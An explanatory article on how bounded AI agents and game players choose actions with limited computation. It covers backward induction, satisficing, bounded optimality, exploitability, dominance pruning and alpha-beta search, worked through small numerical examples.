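# How AI agents with limited computation choose actions in multi-step environments

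## What a bounded agent has to choose, and what makes a shortcut reliable

Artificial intelligence, game theory and economics all study how to plan with limited computation. An agent, which may be a person, a firm, a robot or a program, has to take a series of actions, and each action changes what it can do later. Often other agents act as well. The agent runs out of time or memory long before it can compare every complete plan and pick the best one. Such an agent is a *bounded agent*, and a *shortcut* is any method it uses to choose an action without examining all its plans. A chess program that looks six moves ahead uses a shortcut, and so does a company that signs with the first adequate supplier.

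The basic ideas date from the 1950s, when engineers first planned chess programs and some economists began to doubt that firms maximise anything. They matter again for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes to call such an agent correct if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. That leaves open what "reasonable" should mean. Some shortcuts are proven to give choices as good as those from full computation, or worse by at most a known amount. Others have only a record of good results, which is weak assurance when a single mistake can do serious harm. A game small enough to solve by hand shows what such a proof has to establish.

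### A game with 81 endings

Anna and Boris share a running total that starts at zero. Anna adds 1, 2 or 3 to it, then Boris does, then Anna, then Boris, and the game is over. Boris pays Anna an amount that depends only on the final total:

| Final total | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris pays Anna | 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

One move by one player is a *ply*, so the game lasts four plies. The numbers a player may add are the *actions*, and the amount that changes hands is the *payoff*. The *state* is whatever a player must know about the present to work out what can still happen. In this game, it is the running total and the number of plies left. The game is *zero-sum* because Anna gains exactly what Boris loses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, payoffs are called rewards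 and strategies are called policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists many such pairs of terms.

A *game tree* shows every course the game can take, with a branching point for each decision and a payoff at the end of each path. Anna's opening move creates 3 branches, Boris's reply 9, Anna's next move 27 and Boris's last move 81. The tree therefore has 81 endings and 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 decision points, 10 for Anna and 30 for Boris.

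A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action for every decision point a player could face. Anna has three options at each of ten points, so she has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. Boris has 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Even though the game is simple, pairing each of her strategies with each of his gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ matches, which would take a computer about 385 years at a billion matches per second.

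Suppose Anna knows that Boris always adds 3. Her *best response*, the strategy that does best against given strategies of the others, is to add 3 both times as well, which brings the total to 12 and earns her 10. But if Boris knows her plan, he will change his own. He can raise the total from 3 to 5, wait for Anna to make it 8, then finish on 11 and pay only 2. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone, so the pair in which both always add 3 is not an equilibrium.

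### Backward induction, and where it breaks down

*Backward induction* finds an equilibrium without listing any strategies, by working back from the last move. If the total is 7 and Boris is to finish, he can make it 8, 9 or 10 and pay Anna 5, 4 or 6 respectively. He will choose 9, so the position is worth 4 to Anna. Once every possible last decision has a value, Anna chooses the total with the highest value on her second move. Boris then chooses the total from which Anna can secure the least on his first move, and so on back to the root.

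| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with Boris to make the last move | – | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Value with Anna to make her second move | – | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Value with Boris to make his first move | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Anna should open with 3, which guarantees her 4 points, compared with only 1 for either other opening. She then brings the total to 7 whatever Boris does. The calculation requires two comparisons at each of forty decisions. It yields a plan that remains best from every position in the tree, including those that good play never reaches. Game theorists call this property subgame perfection, and Garrido-Merchán identifies it with Bellman's principle of optimality, which most planning algorithms rely on.

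Anna can reduce the forty decision points further, to sixteen, because what can happen next depends only on the total and the plies left. All paths that lead to the same total with the same number of plies left can share one calculation.

The method visits the tree once, so its running time grows with the size of the tree and not with the far larger number of strategies. But trees also grow quickly. A game with 30 moves at every turn and 80 plies, which is roughly chess, has 30⁸⁰ endings, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, rounded the possibilities for a pair of moves up to a thousand and arrived at 10¹²⁰. He estimated that a machine taking a microsecond per line of play would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A computer a trillion times faster would still need about 10⁹⁴ years.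 Merging the paths that reach the same position reduces the work enormously, but it still leaves too many positions to search, roughly 10⁴³ by Shannon's count.

He also noted that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw, because the game is finite, involves no chance and gives both players full information. Perfect play was impractical because nobody can compute the result for every position. Merely legal play was trivial, so he set out to build something in between.

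### Good enough, or the best program

An agent that cannot find the best action can aim for a satisfactory one, as Herbert Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines its alternatives one at a time, and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. The threshold for satisfactory is the agent's *aspiration level*, which rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are not. Simon later named this method *satisficing*.

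His running example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept any offer that comes on the third day. Backward induction gives the best policy. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so a seller who reaches the second day can expect $16,000 by rejecting only a $12,000 offer that day. On the first day, the seller should accept only $18,000. This policy earns $16,667 on average, while taking the first offer of $15,000 or more earns $16,333. Satisficing costs the seller $333 on average but avoids the calculation.

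We can calculate that $333 only because the example fixes the odds of each offer. Simon pointed out that a seller needs almost complete knowledge of future offers to compute the best acceptance price, and his more realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it. A satisficing agent gets an option that meets its chosen level, if it can find one, but doesn't learn how far that option falls short of the best. Likewise, if Anna wants at least 4 points and happens to examine the right moves first, she can confirm her plan by checking 9 of the 81 endings. These cover Boris's three possible replies, her one answer to each, and the three possible last moves after each answer. She can then stop, but she won't know whether another opening would have given her more points.

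Simon estimated that sixteen plies from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking for clearly won positions instead of the best move, he cut the number to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried. Two positions are not much evidence, and this method works only for a player who can recognise a won position on sight.

Four decades later, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that satisficing describes how people and firms behave but doesn't tell a designer what to build. They found the stricter standards unusable too. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, as though thinking took no time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was right when it began to think, but a chess program like this may be 10⁵⁰ times too slow, so it will run out of time before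 it finds its move.

Their own standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to programs and not to actions. Let M be a machine, let L be the set of programs it can run, and let E be a set of environments, each with a probability. Write V(p, M, E) for the expected payoff when M runs program p, with every delay for thinking counted in. A bounded-optimal program is one that satisfies

p* = argmax V(p, M, E), over all p in L.

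Such a program always exists when L is finite. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them must get the best results at tournament chess on that computer, although Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't know which.

In easier cases one can find the best program. For Anna, the program "bring the total to 3, then to 7" plays perfectly without searching, because somebody did the backward induction beforehand. Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for an agent that must answer by a fixed deadline and has several decision procedures to choose from. Suppose one procedure takes 2 seconds and gives decisions of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a 6-second deadline, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure.

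Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who favours bounded optimality as a goal, concedes that it depends on an assumed set of problems, that there is no obvious rule for choosing the set, and that finding the best program is itself usually intractable. A program can also score well on V despite rare, severe mistakes, because V is an average. For example, a program that earns 10 in 99 out of 100 environments and loses 500 in the remaining one averages 4.9, which ranks it above a program that earns 4 in every environment.

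When opponents also have to pay for computation, its price can change who is likely to win. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai (2006), in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, imagine a chess match between computers for a prize of $100,000, in which each side buys either a $10,000 program or a $50,000 one. The better program raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000, less than the extra $40,000 it costs. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, worth $42,000, so only Black should buy it. Black then wins 87% of the time, although White has the advantage whenever both sides use the same program. Resource-rational analysis, a recent approach in cognitive science that *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) takes up, applies the same idea to a single mind by subtracting a penalty for thinking from the payoff.

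### Two ways to measure a loss

*Regret* measures how much worse a choice is than the best one available in the same circumstances, so it can be used to measure how much an agent loses by taking a shortcut. If Anna opens with 1, she secures 1 point when she could have secured 4, so her regret is 3.

*Exploitability* compares a strategy with equilibrium, on the assumption that the opponent knows the strategy and responds as well as possible. Let v be the equilibrium value of a two-player zero-sum game, which is 4 in Anna's case, and let u(s, t) be her payoff when she plays s and Boris plays t. Then

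exploitability of s = v − min u(s, t), over all strategies t of Boris.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Here are two strategies for Anna, each played first against a Boris who always adds 3 and then against a Boris who responds best:

| Anna's strategy | Payoff if Boris always adds 3 | Regret against that Boris | Payoff against best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
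| Backward induction | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Always add 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Anyone who tested both strategies only against the naive Boris would pick the wrong one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and uses exploitability as a check. But safe play wins less than it could against a weak opponent. *StratFormer* (2026) addresses this trade-off with a system that adapts to its opponents in poker. A best response wins the most against the opponent it was built for, but it may be highly exploitable if the assumptions about that opponent are wrong.

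Published exploitability figures often cover a pair of strategies at once. The figure is usually the average of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. When Anna and Boris both always add 3, she can gain nothing and he can gain 8, so the figure is 4. One player's possible gain can therefore be larger than the average. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, a pair with exploitability ε guarantees only that neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Here ε is 4, so Boris's possible gain of 8 is the most the guarantee allows.

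Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the player using it a fixed amount, and no known method for computing an equilibrium has a running time that stays manageable as games grow. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) divides the existing methods for such games into exact ones that do not scale and scalable ones that are not guaranteed to converge.

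### Three grades of reliability

An *exact shortcut* leads to a choice as good as full examination would, provided the model of the environment is right. Backward induction is exact, as are Anna's merging of paths that reach the same total and dropping an action that some other action always beats. Merging is exact only when the merged cases are equivalent, and players of large poker games have to merge hands that are not. According to *Abstraction Agent* (2026), a poor grouping makes the resulting strategy more exploitable, and the increase can be measured by computing an exact best response in the full game.

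A *bounded-loss shortcut* can lead to a choice worse than the best, but by no more than a stated amount. Suppose Anna works from estimates of the payoffs, each off by at most d. Taking the highest or lowest of several numbers never enlarges an error, so her estimate of the game's value is also off by at most d. The strategy she computes can fall short of its estimated value by at most another d, so she loses at most 2d in total. With d = 1 she will still open with 3, because the openings are three points apart and her errors can narrow that gap by at most two. On her next move she may misjudge whether a total of 7 or 8 is better and lose two points, the most the bound allows.

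A *shortcut without a guarantee* is supported only by its test results. Examples are Simon's pruning of chess lines and always adding 3 because it worked for one afternoon against Boris. Such methods can still be useful, and for many large problems there are no others. But they can fail without warning when the agent meets an opponent or situation that the tests did not include.

Even a proof holds only for the model it starts from. If one of the nine entries in Anna's table is wrong, and she really gets 0 points rather than 4 when Boris finishes on 9, she still opens with 3, goes to 7 and expects 4 points. Boris then finishes on 9 and she gets nothing. Her calculation is correct, but with the right table she would have opened with 1 and secured a point. A bounded-loss method that assumed a maximum error of 1 would have done no better, because the error here is 4.

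Simplifying the model often makes an exact method feasible. Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, gives an example from his work with Holt, Modigliani and Muth. A company with uncertain orders wants to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of changing its output and workforce. The general problem was too large to compute. If every cost is quadratic, the best rule is linear and requires only the expected sales, not the full range of possibilities. That rule is optimal for a company with quadratic costs, but Simon said it was at best satisfactory for the actual company. He saw no general reason to prefer an optimum in a simplified world to a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one.

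## Removing actions that some other choice always beats

Backward induction rejects an action only after working out everything that could follow it. An agent can sometimes reject an action sooner if another choice gives a better result whatever happens next. Suppose Boris hides four coins in one of his hands. Anna may point at a hand and keep what it holds, take one coin from the table, or decline to play.

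| Anna's action | Coins in left hand | Coins in right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Point left | 4 | 0 |
| Point right | 0 | 4 |
| Take one coin | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Taking one coin always pays more than declining, so it *strictly dominates* declining. Pointing left only *weakly dominates* declining, because it never pays less and sometimes pays more, but both pay nothing if the coins are in the right hand. Let u(a, t) be the payoff from action a when the other players do t. Action a strictly dominates b if u(a, t) > u(b, t) for every t. It weakly dominates b if u(a, t) ≥ u(b, t) for every t and u(a, t) > u(b, t) for at least one t.

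Anna can cross out declining without any idea of where Boris tends to hide coins. If the payoffs are correct, removing a strictly dominated action never removes the best one, whatever the opponent does. Crossing out a weakly dominated action doesn't lower the best payoff she can expect either, as long as Boris's choice doesn't depend on what she has crossed out, because an action at least as good always remains. Removing weakly dominated actions causes problems when players reason about what the others have crossed out.

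### An action that only a mixture beats

No single action dominates taking one coin, because pointing to either side pays less than 1 if the four coins are on the other side. But if Anna tosses a fair coin to decide where to point, she gets 2 on average wherever the four coins are, so this mixture strictly dominates taking one coin. If she instead points left with probability p, she gets 4p on average when the coins are on the left and 4(1 − p) when they are on the right. Both exceed 1 for any p between ¼ and ¾, so those mixtures also strictly dominate taking one coin.

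A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can search all mixtures at once. To test action k, choose a probability pⱼ for each other action j, and a margin m, so as to

maximise m, subject to Σⱼ pⱼ u(j, t) ≥ u(k, t) + m for every t, with pⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ pⱼ = 1.

Some mixture strictly dominates k exactly when the largest possible m is above zero. For taking one coin, the largest m is 1, which the even mixture achieves. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, prove that solving one linear program per action is enough to check for dominance in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Their program for weak dominance requires the mixture's payoff to be at least k's for every t, and maximises the mixture's total gain over k, summed across all t. If that total is positive, the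 mixture weakly dominates k.

*Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long, 2024) proves a tight limit on how many actions the mixture needs, which depends on how many actions the opponent has. Against Boris's two hands, a mixture of two actions is always enough.

In reinforcement learning, designers often use an *action mask*, which stops a program from choosing certain actions. Garrido-Merchán argues that only strict dominance justifies such a mask, and that comparing actions in pairs will miss cases like the single coin. If a program learns its payoffs from experience and each estimate is off by at most d, the true margin by which an action is dominated can be 2d smaller than the computed one, so a computed margin of 1 justifies the mask only when errors stay below 0.5. Even then, an action that did worse against every opponent so far may do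 better against the next.

A proof by mixture also relies on averages. Anna's coin toss leaves her with nothing half the time, whereas the single coin is certain. Suppose the value she places on money is its square root, so that four coins are worth 2 to her and one coin is worth 1. The even mixture is then worth 1 on average, the same as the single coin, and no mixture dominates the single coin. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that dominance by a single action requires no assumption about attitudes to risk. If the zero in the table stands for a crashed aircraft, the designer has to make the payoffs fully reflect how bad a crash is before pruning the safe option.

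### Removing actions in rounds

Removing one player's action can make another player's action removable. In this example from Conitzer and Sandholm, each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At first, neither Up nor Down dominates the other. But Left always gives the column player 1 and Right always gives 0, so we remove Right. Once only Left remains, Up is better than Down for the row player, so we remove Down too. *Iterated elimination* repeats such removals until no dominated action remains.

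Each round of elimination assumes more than the one before. The column player can drop Right by looking only at his own payoffs. The row player can drop Down only if she knows his payoffs and trusts him to act on them. In a longer chain, he would have to trust that she had reasoned this way about him. Garrido-Merchán notes that a program learning from its own rewards can discover the eliminations in the first round but none of the later ones, which depend on how the other players reason. Level-k models of reasoning stop the chain after a fixed number of rounds.

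The row player can calculate how much she is relying on that trust. If the column player chooses Right by mistake with probability q, Up earns 1 − q on average and Down earns q, so Up is better as long as he errs less than half the time. If Up earned −100 against Right instead of 0, elimination would remove the same actions, but Up would be better only if q were below 1/102, or about 1%.

Backward induction is a form of iterated elimination that starts by removing inferior last moves. Until those moves are removed, dominance can't determine Anna's opening in the counting game, because opening with 1 could earn her 9 points if Boris plays badly, more than the 4 that opening with 3 guarantees.

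Under strict dominance, the order of removal doesn't affect which actions survive. Suppose one row beats another in every column. If a column is deleted, the better row still wins in all the columns that remain. If the better row is deleted, it's because some other action or mixture beats it, and that action or mixture also beats the worse row. A removable action therefore stays removable until it is removed, so every order ends with the same set.

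This argument fails if a program saves time by testing only mixtures of two actions. Here are one player's payoffs in a slight variant of an example by Conitzer and Sandholm:

| Action | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An equal mixture of A and B yields 3.5, 3.5 and 1, which beats C. An equal mixture of C and D yields 1.5 in every case, which beats E. A program that checks only mixtures of two actions can safely start by removing either C or E, but the order affects how many actions are left. If it removes E and then C, three are left. If it removes C first, four are left, because no pair of the others beats E, although an equal mixture of A, B and D would.

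Elimination may also stop before only one action is left. Once Anna has removed the options of declining and taking one coin, she still has to guess between two hands, and neither guess dominates the other. To choose between them, she needs an equilibrium strategy or a forecast of what Boris will do.

### Weak dominance depends on the order

Under weak dominance, two players can apply the rules correctly and still reach different outcomes:

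| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If the row player removes Top first, Right gives the column player 1 against both remaining rows, while Left gives 1 against Middle and 0 against Bottom. The column player therefore removes Left, and the payoffs are (2, 1). If the row player removes Bottom first, Left gives the column player 1 against both remaining rows, while Right gives 0 against Top and 1 against Middle. The column player therefore removes Right, and the payoffs are (1, 1). Removing Bottom first halves the row player's payoff and leaves the column player's unchanged.

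The earlier argument fails because weak dominance may depend on a single column. Once Left is removed, Middle and Bottom give the same payoffs, so Middle no longer dominates Bottom. Pauly (2018) notes in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* that any equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, under both strict and weak dominance. But weak elimination can lose equilibria because, unlike strict elimination, it can remove an action that an equilibrium uses. This matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium has the same value.

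Finding the most favourable order can be very hard. In *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993) classified a range of questions about elimination and concluded that they are simple for strict dominance but complicated for weaker forms of dominance. Conitzer and Sandholm then proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of weak elimination removes a given action, even in two-player games whose only payoffs are 0 and 1. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game with two actions for each variable. Any order of elimination can remove only one of the two, and the choice of which to remove sets the variable to true or false. An order can remove the target action only if these values make the whole formula true.

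Checking whether an action can be removed is easier when two players' interests are directly opposed. *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2010) gives a polynomial-time test for whether some order of elimination removes a given action in two-player constant-sum games, a slight generalisation of zero-sum games. Deciding whether some order leaves exactly a given smaller game is still NP-complete. *On Iterated Dominance, Matrix Elimination, and Matched Paths* (Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, 2010) studies games with many players in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. Deciding whether weak elimination can solve such a game is NP-complete even with three actions per player. The paper leaves the case of two actions open.

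A bounded agent can avoid these questions by removing actions in any one order, which takes only polynomial time, and accepting the equilibrium it reaches. But even strict elimination can be slow on large games. Pauly shows that, with three or more different payoff values, strict elimination belongs to a class of problems that parallel computers are unlikely to speed up much, since each removal may depend on the one before.

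### Removing single moves from a game tree

Ruling out a bad strategy in a multi-step game may not shrink the game tree. For example, a poker strategy that folds both aces and a weak hand is bad, but good strategies may also fold the weak hand, so that fold has to stay in the tree. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore defines dominance for an action at a decision point. An action is dominated if some strategy that reaches the point and avoids the action earns more than every strategy that reaches it and takes the action, whatever the opponents do on the way to that point and afterwards.

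To decide whether an action in a card game can be removed, Ganzfried's test averages over the cards and compares the most the player can guarantee without the action with the most the action could earn if the opponents helped. If the guarantee is higher, the action can be removed. Linear programs find both numbers, so testing the whole tree takes polynomial time. A cruder test would remove an action only if every ending after it had a lower payoff than every ending after some other action. In Ganzfried's poker example, folding a pair of aces loses $100, while betting everything on them can lose $1,600 if the cards fall badly. The cruder test therefore can't remove the fold, even though aces are the best starting hand.

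Ganzfried presents the test as complete, but his proof assumes that opponents can respond differently to each action, which they can't do when everyone moves at once. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting might yield 5 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects, while cooperating yields 3 or 0. Defecting is always better, but the test fails to remove cooperation because defecting guarantees only 1 and cooperating could yield 3. The test is still safe, because it removes an action only when another action guarantees more than the first could ever yield.

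He tried the method on a two-player form of Texas hold'em in which players may only go all-in or fold. Each player has 169 distinct starting hands. With stacks of eight big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), elimination settled the choice for 85 of one player's hands and 99 of the other's. That cuts the first player's strategies from 2¹⁶⁹ to 2⁸⁴, or from roughly 10⁵¹ to 10²⁵. With stacks of five big blinds, five rounds of elimination left 25 hands undecided for one player and 16 for the other. With stacks of three or four, elimination solved the game.

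A single linear program can solve these small games without any elimination, and Ganzfried expects elimination to reduce computation more in games with more players. He also warns that some games contain many undominated actions that are not part of any equilibrium. Other kinds of pruning can skip such actions. Alpha-beta cut-offs in chess programs use values already found elsewhere in the tree, and regret-based pruning in poker programs uses an action's poor results so far.

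Private information can make a dominating mixture of strategies easier to find than a single dominating strategy. A player with 20 possible hands and 3 actions has 3²⁰ strategies without randomisation, about 3.5 billion. In games where each player receives private information and then acts once, Conitzer and Sandholm show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any single strategy without randomisation dominates a given strategy. We can decide whether a mixture dominates it by solving one linear program.

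### Plans for a state the agent can't see

The same test works when the unknown is a fact about the world rather than an opponent's move. In a *partially observable* problem, the agent can't see the state directly, so it acts on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Every plan for the remaining steps has a *value vector* that lists its expected payoff in each state.

Suppose Anna believes that the four coins are in the left hand with probability b. The vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) are then worth 4b, 4(1 − b) and 1. The better of the two guesses is worth at least 2 at every belief, so she can prune (1, 1), the vector for taking the single coin. She doesn't have to choose between the guesses at random, because the mixture is only needed to prove that one of them beats the single coin at each belief.

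If the table holds three coins instead of one, the agent has to keep the vector (3, 3). Taking the three coins is never best when the agent knows where the four coins are, because pointing at them earns more. But when b is between ¼ and ¾, taking the three coins is worth more than either guess. An agent that kept only the plans that are best in some known state would discard the plan it needs when it is unsure.

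Pruning matters because the number of plans grows quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, n plans for the later steps combine into 2n² plans that start one step earlier, so two plans become 8, then 128, then 32,768. If pruning cuts the 8 to 4, the next step produces 32 plans instead of 128. The agent loses nothing by pruning, because whatever its current belief, some remaining plan is at least as good as any pruned one.

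Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein extended this method in 2004 to several agents that each make their own observations. Each agent must account for the others' plans as well as the hidden state, so its vectors need a number for every combination of state and other agents' plans. With two states and one other agent that has eight plans, each vector has sixteen numbers. The method builds plans backwards from the last step and prunes each agent's plans in turn. Removing a plan for one agent deletes entries from the other agents' vectors, which may allow more of their plans to be removed.

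If the agents share a payoff, at least one best joint plan always survives, because replacing a dominated plan never lowers that payoff. If their interests conflict, removing weakly dominated plans can discard equilibria. In either case, the number of surviving plans can still grow too large within a few steps.

### States that are worse in every respect

A planner can also discard whole states. Suppose a route planner finds two ways to bring a truck to the same depot at noon with the same load. One leaves 200 litres of fuel in the tank and the other leaves 100. If the truck can complete a route from there with 100 litres, it can complete the same route with 200. The planner can therefore drop the state with less fuel and every state it would have explored from there. Dropping a state this way doesn't make the best available plan any worse, provided that every plan that works from the dropped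 state also works from the other one and earns at least as much.

Adding a bridge with a 12,000 kg limit can make it a mistake to discard the state with less fuel. The truck and its load weigh 11,900 kg without fuel, and diesel weighs about 0.85 kg per litre. The truck therefore weighs 12,070 kg with 200 litres and 11,985 kg with 100, so it can cross only with the smaller amount. If the detour costs €90 more than the bridge, discarding the state with less fuel loses €90. The output doesn't reveal the mistake, because the planner still returns a legal route and labels it the cheapest.

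Adding weight to the comparison fixes the problem. The fuller truck has more fuel but the emptier one is lighter, so the planner keeps both states. If the driver can pump out surplus fuel without penalty, the original rule is exact again, because the fuller truck can do whatever the emptier one can.

Pruning becomes less effective with each additional measure used to compare states. If 1,000 states were ranked independently and at random on each measure, an average of about 7 would survive pruning with two measures and about 29 with three. Leaving out a relevant measure speeds up the search but may discard the best route.

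### Actions that are almost dominated

Strictly dominated actions may be too rare to make a search manageable, so an agent may also drop actions that are only slightly better than the ones it keeps. The cost of doing so has a simple limit. Let V(s, h) be the highest expected total payoff available from state s with h steps left. Suppose the agent always takes an action that would earn at least V(s, h) − ε if it played perfectly afterwards. Let L(h) be the most it can lose in total over h steps. Its first action costs at most ε, and the remaining steps cost at most L(h − 1) wherever that action leads. So

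L(h) ≤ ε + L(h − 1), with L(0) = 0, which gives L(H) ≤ Hε over H steps.

An agent that removes nearly dominated actions with ε = 0.1 loses at most 5 over 50 steps. This limit can't be improved in general, because an agent that loses 0.1 at every step loses 5 in total. The limit also grows with the length of the task. To keep the loss below 1 over the same 50 steps, the agent needs an ε below 0.02.

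The value ε must include later consequences. A driver who skips a fuel stop may save a little time today but run out of fuel tomorrow, so the small saving doesn't show that skipping is close to the best action. If the agent's estimate of each long-run value is off by at most d, the action with the highest estimate is within 2d of the best, and the total loss can reach 2dH. Anna's loss in the counting game stayed within 2d because only the final payoffs were uncertain, whereas new errors at every step can add up.

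The bound covers only the agent's own actions. Suppose a supplier earns 1.00 by delivering and 0.95 by defaulting, while the buyer gains 10 from a delivery and loses 100 from a default. Defaulting is nearly dominated for the supplier because it earns only 0.05 less, but a buyer who leaves it out of the model for that reason risks losing 100. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because the agent gains whatever the opponent loses by choosing a slightly worse action.

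### Dominance without a guarantee

Some programs use a kind of dominance to improve a strategy step by step, with no proof that they will end up with a good one. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, look for a strategy that is certain to reach a goal even though the agent can't tell some states apart and must choose the same action in them. Finding a winning strategy under this restriction is very hard in general, but it is much easier when the agent can see everything.

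Their program starts with one of those easier strategies, which the real agent may be unable to follow because it prescribes different actions in states that look alike. The program goes through each group of states that look alike and replaces part of the strategy whenever it finds a dominating alternative. One rule accepts a change that removes conflicting instructions without adding to the states the agent might reach. The other accepts a change that narrows the set of reachable states without adding conflicts. The program stops when neither rule accepts another change or time runs out. If it found a starting strategy, it will have a strategy to return whenever it stops.

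They compared it with DominoDFS, an earlier program that searches directly for strategies the agent can carry out. Both had 90 seconds per problem, with ten problems of each kind:

| Problem | States | Usable winning strategy found by the new program | Found by DominoDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, small groups of similar states | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Random, large groups of similar states | 1,000 | 10% | 0% |
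| Drone visiting 5 places | 330 | 60% | 90% |
| Drone visiting 10 places | 10,648 | 60% | 0% |

DominoDFS did better on the small drone problem, where it could search more of the strategies, and ran out of time on the larger ones. The new program had trouble when many states looked alike. On the random problems with large groups of such states, it reduced the average number of states with conflicting instructions from 584 to 347, but the agent usually still couldn't carry out the resulting strategy. The tests also left out problems with no winning strategy even for an agent that sees everything, which made up about 30% of the random problems.

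The remaining conflicts make a failure easy to detect. A usable strategy may still exist, though, because a search that makes small improvements can get stuck before reaching one.

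## Looking ahead to a fixed depth with pruning

Dominance lets an agent reject an action without searching what follows it. An agent that does search can reject much more. Once it has found one good line of play, it can drop any other line as soon as that line turns out worse. Suppose Anna has three moves, Boris has three replies to each, and she knows only some of the payoffs:

| Anna's move | Boris's first reply | Second reply | Third reply |
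|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 3 | ? | ? |
| C | 8 | 4 | ? |

*Minimax* is another name for backward induction in a zero-sum game. Boris would answer A with his first reply, so A is worth 5 to Anna. He can limit her to at most 3 after B and at most 4 after C, whatever the question marks stand for. Anna can therefore tell from only six of the nine endings that she should play A.

*Alpha-beta* search applies this reasoning at every depth by keeping two numbers. Alpha is the highest score Anna is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Boris can already hold her to. After the program has searched A, alpha is 5. At B, the first reply lowers beta to 3, which is below alpha, so the program leaves B. At C, the first reply lowers beta only to 8, so the program continues, but the second lowers it to 4 and the program leaves C too. In deeper trees, the same test also lets the program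 skip some of Anna's moves. If one of Boris's replies holds her to 5 and she finds a move worth 7 after another, he will avoid the second reply, so her remaining moves there don't matter.

Alpha-beta can skip positions and still find the same value as minimax, along with a move that achieves it. But it finds only an upper limit on the value of a move it cuts off. If A became unavailable, Anna couldn't tell whether B or C was the better substitute, because the third reply to C might leave her far worse off than anything after B.

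A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after a fixed number of plies and applies an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good a position is. The simplest kind adds up the values of the pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same result as searching every line to that depth, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

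### Searching the best moves first

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If Boris's second reply to C had come first, Anna would have needed five endings instead of six. Five is the minimum for this tree. In general, with b moves at every turn and d plies, alpha-beta examines at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 endings,

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.

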